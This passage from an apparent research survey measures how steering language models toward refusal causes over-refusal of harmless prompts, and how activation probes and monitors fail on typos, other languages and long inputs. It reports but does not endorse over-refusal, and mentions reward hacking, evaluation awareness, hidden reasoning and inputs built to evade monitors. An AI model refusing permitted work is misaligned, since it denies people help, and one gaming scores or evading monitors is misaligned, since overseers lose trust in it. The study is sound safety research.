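Always-on steering has harmful side effects, and their severity depends on how the model behaves without steering. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), Tülu 3 8B refused 16% of 100 safe XSTest prompts without steering. Adding one refusal vector raised this to 50% at a strength of 2 and 98% at a strength of 4. None of the answers were incoherent or off-topic, so a check on text quality would not have detected the extra refusals.

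*Steer2Edit* (2026) reports a more gradual rise in over-refusal for Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused 60.1% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts before steering. Constant steering at the highest strength tested raised over-refusal to 76.0% and the average safety score from 49.9% to 80.1%. The paper's own method, which edits selected components of the model's weights, reached a safety score of 88.1% with over-refusal at 66.4%. Choosing where in the model to intervene can therefore also make steering more selective, even without a gate on the input.

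*PatchBench* gives the most direct test of a gate. For each of four models, it collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Another model, Mistral Large, then wrote 29 variations on each prompt. Nineteen keep the harmful intent, five keep the structure but ask for something harmless, and five use the alarming words in a harmless question. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless variations refused. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to how harmful the prompt appears.

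| Steering | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 1.4 | 32.2 / 0.8 | 31.2 / 2.9 | 18.2 / 1.2 |
| Always on | 95.6 / 33.2 | 89.9 / 36.8 | 88.4 / 52.2 | 87.1 / 71.6 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 17.6 | 67.5 / 8.6 | 81.5 / 29.2 | 58.5 / 23.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 5.8 | 73.2 / 4.2 | 87.7 / 26.2 | 65.8 / 5.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 15.6 | 77.2 / 4.0 | 88.5 / 34.7 | 87.6 / 13.3 |

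CAST caused far fewer mistaken refusals than always-on steering, but many more than in its original test on ordinary Alpaca prompts. Both methods use the same vector and strength here, so the earlier formula for a gate's false-alarm rate applies. It suggests that the gate fired on 22% to 53% of the harmless variations, compared with 0.3% to 7.0% of the Alpaca prompts.

MMLU scores barely reflected the increase in refusals of harmless prompts. On Llama, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points while refusals of harmless variations rose by 26.3 points. On Gemma, MMLU fell by 0.52 points and these refusals rose by 22.0 points. CAST's errors on Llama came more from prompts with a similar structure, while its errors on Gemma came more from prompts with the same alarming words.

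In all four models, AlphaSteer did better than CAST on both harmful and harmless prompts but lost more on MMLU. It lost about 10 points on both Mistral and Gemma, where CAST lost 1.2 and 0.5. The AlphaSteer paper had reported almost no loss of capability in its own tests. Which method has the smaller side effects depends on whether a developer cares more about borderline requests or general knowledge.

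*C-ΔΘ* compares always-on steering with CAST on six models and five refusal topics, and shows how much a gate's quality can vary. Always-on steering refused between 22% and 68% of harmless prompts. For crime, CAST worked well on Llama 3.1 8B, refusing 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. On Llama 3.2 1B, it refused 48.6% of harmless prompts, the same as always-on steering, so the gate apparently fired on everything. For sexual content on Llama 3.2 3B, it refused only 9.8% of harmful prompts, so either the gate rarely fired or steering had little effect. These are single runs by a team with a competing method, but failures this large are unlikely to be noise.

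### Mathematics

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares several selective methods on XSTest and mathematics. SafeSwitch uses a trained probe on the model's activations to decide when to encourage refusal. The table gives the percentages of safe XSTest prompts answered and GSM8K problems solved.

| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest | GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B: XSTest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
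| None | 93.6 | 74.6 | 96.8 | 82.9 |
| CAST | 87.6 | 0.4 | 93.2 | 1.1 |
| AdaSteer | 94.4 | 71.8 | 90.4 | 7.4 |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 74.3 | 95.2 | 83.2 |

CAST lowered XSTest scores by only a few points but removed almost all of the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. SafeSwitch preserved mathematics scores but caused many more refusals of safe XSTest prompts. Testing either method on only one of these datasets could miss its main failure.

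Kwon and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues plotted CAST's similarity scores for mathematics problems, and both groups found many of them on the harmful side of the threshold. This is good evidence that the gates misfired. They probably did so because they had learned to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions, which mathematics problems don't closely resemble. As in the earlier comparison with AlphaSteer, the steering strength may also have contributed to the side effects. Kwon and colleagues did not test always-on steering here, so their results can't separate the two causes.

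These results also contrast with those in *PatchBench*, where CAST lost at most 3.4 points on MMLU. The studies calibrated their gates separately, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions look different from GSM8K's word problems. Running both benchmarks with the same gate would show which difference matters.

ALTSTEER itself preserved both abilities, but it has an easier task than CAST. Its gate fires when the prompt's activations align, on average over all layers, with the model's own refusal direction. It therefore mostly selects prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse, and the steering is meant to add an explanation and a safe alternative. On Llama, the refusal rate for harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset was 74.9% without steering and 73.8% with it. The low rate of over-refusal is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the gate could add missing refusals while keeping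 over-refusal as low.

The gate also misses more harmful prompts in exchange for fewer false alarms. On Llama, 95.9% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful, but it missed 23.5% of harmful prompts. A gate that read only the steered layer missed just 9.6%, but more than a quarter of the prompts that triggered it were harmless. On Qwen, the single-layer gate fired on nearly every prompt.

### Steering to reduce over-refusal

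Developers can also steer an overcautious model toward answering more harmless prompts. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that every method it tested reduced over-refusal without harming general ability or refusals of plainly harmful requests, but also made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The paper measures general ability with MMLU, GSM8K and fluency. It measures safety with JailbreakBench, with and without added jailbreak text, and the loss of safety appeared only when that text was added.

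### Comparisons still missing

The largest gap is the lack of a comparison between gates and feedback methods on the same hard harmless prompts. Tests of the feedback methods Activation-LQR and CLABS did not measure over-refusal when the methods steered toward refusal. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test that includes refusal, covers four ungated methods but no feedback controllers like these.

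Gated DIM in *SteeringSafety* comes closest to testing what happens when a controller raises refusal to a high setpoint on a mistakenly flagged prompt, since it combines a gate with simple feedback from layer to layer. But *SteeringSafety* uses it to remove refusal, so the results don't show the effect of raising refusal on such a prompt.

A fair test would use one model and one refusal vector to compare a constant push, a gated push, a live controller and a gated controller. Each would need to refuse the same share of harmful prompts, because otherwise a method can look more selective just by steering less. *C-ΔΘ* tried to match refusal rates across its methods, but CAST's rates on harmful prompts still ranged from 9.8% to 90.2%. The test should also include programming, where requests to "kill a process" are routine, because none of these evaluations of gated refusal covers it.

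## When detection fails: new inputs, other languages and adversaries

A gate that works on its developer's test prompts can misfire on a language, length or subject that the tests left out, as CAST did on mathematics problems. The harm from a wrong measurement depends on how the steering method uses it.

### What a wrong reading does to each design

Software can compute a feature strength exactly, so a reading is usually wrong because the same strength corresponds to a different degree of the behaviour than it did during calibration. For example, an equally helpful answer may have a lower feature strength in Swahili than in English. A behaviour's "true strength" here means the value it would have had on the calibration prompts.

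Suppose a prompt has a true strength of 0 and the target is 2. The table shows the final strength under four designs. The gate adds 2 if the reading is below 1. The schedule adds 3 for readings below −1, 2 for readings from −1 to 1, and 1 for higher readings. The controller adds 2 minus the reading.

| Design | Correct reading | Reading 1.5 too high | Reading 2 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
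| Gate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Schedule | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Controller | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The constant push is unaffected because it uses no reading. The gate may still work normally, but it can also wrongly do nothing or apply a full push to a harmless prompt, so its error is never larger than one push. The schedule applies a strength meant for some other prompt, and the size of its error depends on how that strength is limited. DSAS never exceeds a full push, while AlphaSteer's score has no upper limit.

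Any error in its reading makes the controller miss the target by the same amount in the opposite direction. A cap does the same when the reading is too low, but pushes too little or not at all when the reading is too high.

### Feedback can't correct its own sensor

Control engineers distinguish disturbances, which change the plant, from sensor errors, which change only the reading. Let $x$ be the true value, $d$ its value without control, $r$ the setpoint and $n$ the sensor error, so that the controller reads $x + n$. If each unit of measured error leads to a correction of $L$ units, then

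$$x = d + L(r - x - n), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x = \frac{d}{1+L} + \frac{L}{1+L}\,(r - n)$$

As $L$ grows, the disturbance's share shrinks toward zero, but the sensor error's share grows toward the whole of $n$.

In the heated house with a gain of 7 kilowatts per degree, $L$ is 14. If the temperature outdoors falls by 3 degrees, the room cools by only 0.2 degrees. If a draught makes the thermostat read 3 degrees too low, the room ends up 2.8 degrees warmer. With a gain of 1, the room would cool by 1 degree in the first case and warm by 2 degrees in the second. A higher gain therefore reduces the effect of the weather but increases the effect of a thermostat error. The thermostat's reading also doesn't reveal the error, since it shows 18.8° in the draught, close to the 19° it showed before, while the room is at 21.8°.

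The same trade-off applies to steering controllers that measure live activations. They can compensate for a prompt that moves the model away from the setpoint, but not for a prompt that changes what the feature strength means.

### A floor calibrated in English

Activation capping raises the feature strength to a floor, which Lu and colleagues calibrated on English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked whether that floor suits other languages. They rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using machine translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. They then projected the model's average default answer in each language onto the English axis and compared the result with the English floor. They did this at layers 46 to 53, the layers that Lu and colleagues capped.

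The average default answer lay above the floor in English but below it in the other 30 languages, where capping would tend to push ordinary answers even if the model had not drifted. The projection tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web, and had a correlation of 0.83 with a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Computing the direction differently gave average projections of 47 for languages with more than 1% of the pages, 37 for those with 0.1% to 1%, and 20 for the rest. Default answers followed the same trend in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

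These figures are averages, so some English answers may fall below the floor and some Swahili answers may lie above it. Yoo and colleagues didn't run capping in the other languages, so its effect on the model's answers in those languages is unknown. They suggest calibrating the floor separately for each language, but they didn't test that.

Whether separate floors would help depends on why the readings are low. Sensor error is part of the reason. At layer 32, the Swahili axis has a cosine similarity of 0.378 with the English one, so a measurement along the English axis captures about 38% of the Swahili difference between the default persona and other roles. Spanish has the highest similarity to English, at 0.911. Noise doesn't explain the low Swahili similarity, because two independent versions of the Swahili axis have a similarity of 0.886 to each other.

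But the model may also be closer to leaving its usual persona in these languages, which would be a real disturbance. Language models comply with harmful requests more often in languages with little training text. Yoo and colleagues measured how far Qwen's activations moved from the default when a role-playing jailbreak produced a clearly harmful answer. The distance averaged 0.057 of a typical activation's length in three languages with little web text and 0.080 in two with a lot. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence. If the difference is real, lowering the floor to match each language's ordinary answers would remove the extra correction in the languages where it is most needed.

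The direction seems to transfer across languages better than the floor does. Yoo and colleagues applied constant pushes in nine languages while the model answered 315 unsafe requests combined with the jailbreak. The strongest push toward the Assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%. Each language's own axis did slightly better than the English axis at every strength, but the only statistically significant difference was 1.8 percentage points. They scaled the pushes to the typical length of activations in each language, so even a constant push needed some calibration.

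### Typing errors and unfamiliar text

A gate classifies activations much as a probe does, so studies of probes indicate how gates may behave on unfamiliar text. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the end of the user's message. They set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered the probe. It detected 97.4% of the original malicious prompts, but only 85.4% after the team added an average of 3.3 small typing errors per message.

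The spelling errors changed the models' activations much more than their interpretation of the prompts. Another language model compared three models' answers to clean and misspelled prompts, and judged that they had interpreted the intent the same way in 94.6% of cases. But a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect on later tokens fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is most vulnerable to typos near the end of a message.

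Probes that combined measurements from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point on the same errors. But when typos occurred throughout the text, a probe that averaged over every token lost 16.8 points, while the one that read only the last token lost 6.9. Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad measurement, but it helps less when many measurements are bad. CAST averages over the prompt and CFP reads one token at a time, so they would probably be vulnerable to different kinds of noise.

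Prompts from an unfamiliar source hurt detection more than typos did. When David and colleagues trained probes on all but one of their 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, depending on the probe. On the seven test sets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the last-token probe detected only 38.9% of the malicious ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. They had recalibrated the threshold for each test set, so the probe must have separated the two groups poorly.

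*Legible Failures* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. It uses a probe to detect when a model has confused which facts in its prompt belong together. On all six models tested, the probe stayed more informative than the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material was new. With two changes at once, this held for five of the six. The paper also tests conditional steering, changing the activations only if the probe and the model's answer disagree. This raised accuracy on all eight models tested. Among these results, the tests with new wording come closest to testing paraphrase, but the task is much narrower than detecting harmful requests.

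### Long prompts and conversations

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not long prompts. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last row shows the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying the text directly.

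| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Sum of highest scores | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
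| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because a short request hardly changes an average over so many tokens. CAST's condition check also averages over the prompt, so it may have the same weakness.

Using the highest scores solves this problem, but a longer text gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance of triggering at least one. A single false alarm would steer the whole answer if the gate latches, but it affects only one push if the gate decides separately at each token.

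A probe that takes the highest average score over any ten successive tokens worked well on long prompts, but it still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included similar conversations. The harmless chats in this test were also about computer security, which makes them unusually hard to classify.

Overall accuracy can hide whether a detector is missing attacks or raising false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows this with detectors that read text instead of activations. One detector missed many attacks in computer code but rarely flagged harmless code prompts. Another detected attacks in code but flagged many harmless legal texts. If these detectors controlled when refusal steering was applied, the first would often leave attacks unsteered, and the second would make the model refuse legitimate legal questions.

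People can also design inputs to evade activation-based detectors. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### How developers use activation monitors

Despite these weaknesses, several developers use activation probes, often as a first check that takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic has a similar design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in which a probe checks each exchange and a language model examines the suspicious ones.

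OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring. The higher layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. The probes check every token the model generates and escalate worrying signals, according to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*.

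Monitors that read only a model's text may miss more as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

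These disclosures are about detection, not conditional steering. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* summarises the company's approach as alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and proposes pausing a run when they detect a problem. A company could still use conditional steering in a deployed model without disclosing it.

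*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness, or recognition that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* says this was part of the company's misalignment evaluations. If steering fails in an evaluation, it may spoil a test result, but it does not affect a customer.

A probe can be accurate enough for a first check in monitoring but not for steering, where its errors do more harm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 9,900 harmless prompts, a second model has to check 99 extra prompts. The same errors in a refusal gate would mean that up to 99 users get a refusal.

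### Repairing the measurement

Recalibrating the threshold helps if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts shift together. Suppose harmless prompts usually score 0, harmful ones score 4, and the threshold is 2. If both groups score 3 points lower in a new language, a threshold of −1 works as well as 2 did. But if only the harmful prompts' scores fall, from 4 to 1, the groups are closer together and no threshold can separate them as well as before. The typing errors had this second effect, and David and colleagues found that moving the threshold could not restore the original combination of detections and false alarms.

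Two other repairs worked better in their tests. Training the probe on messages with typing errors reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 3.7. Adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and reading the activation at its end, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The model then discards the passage and answers as usual. On unfamiliar datasets, the added passage raised detection from 38.9% to 47.2%, which is still too low for most uses. The team tested both repairs on a probe, not on a steering gate.

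Kramár and colleagues also combined detectors, letting the probe decide clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cheaper setting had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Adding a model that reads the text probably helps a probe more than adding another probe on the same activations, because the model's mistakes are less likely to coincide with the first probe's. For steering, however, the second check would have to finish before the answer starts, or the gate would have to switch on partway through.

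A third possibility is to apply a weak push to every prompt and have the gate add the rest, so that a missed prompt still gets some steering. None of the gated methods compared here was tested with this design, but a rough calculation suggests it would work poorly for refusal. Suppose the weak push raises the log-odds of refusal by 1, following the rule that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas. A missed harmful prompt with a 20% chance of refusal would rise to 40%, and a harmless prompt with a 1% chance would rise to 2.7%. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful and the gate misses a fifth of them, the weak push adds about 4 correct refusals and 165 mistaken ones. This design makes more sense for a trait such as a calm tone, which does little harm in answers that don't need it.
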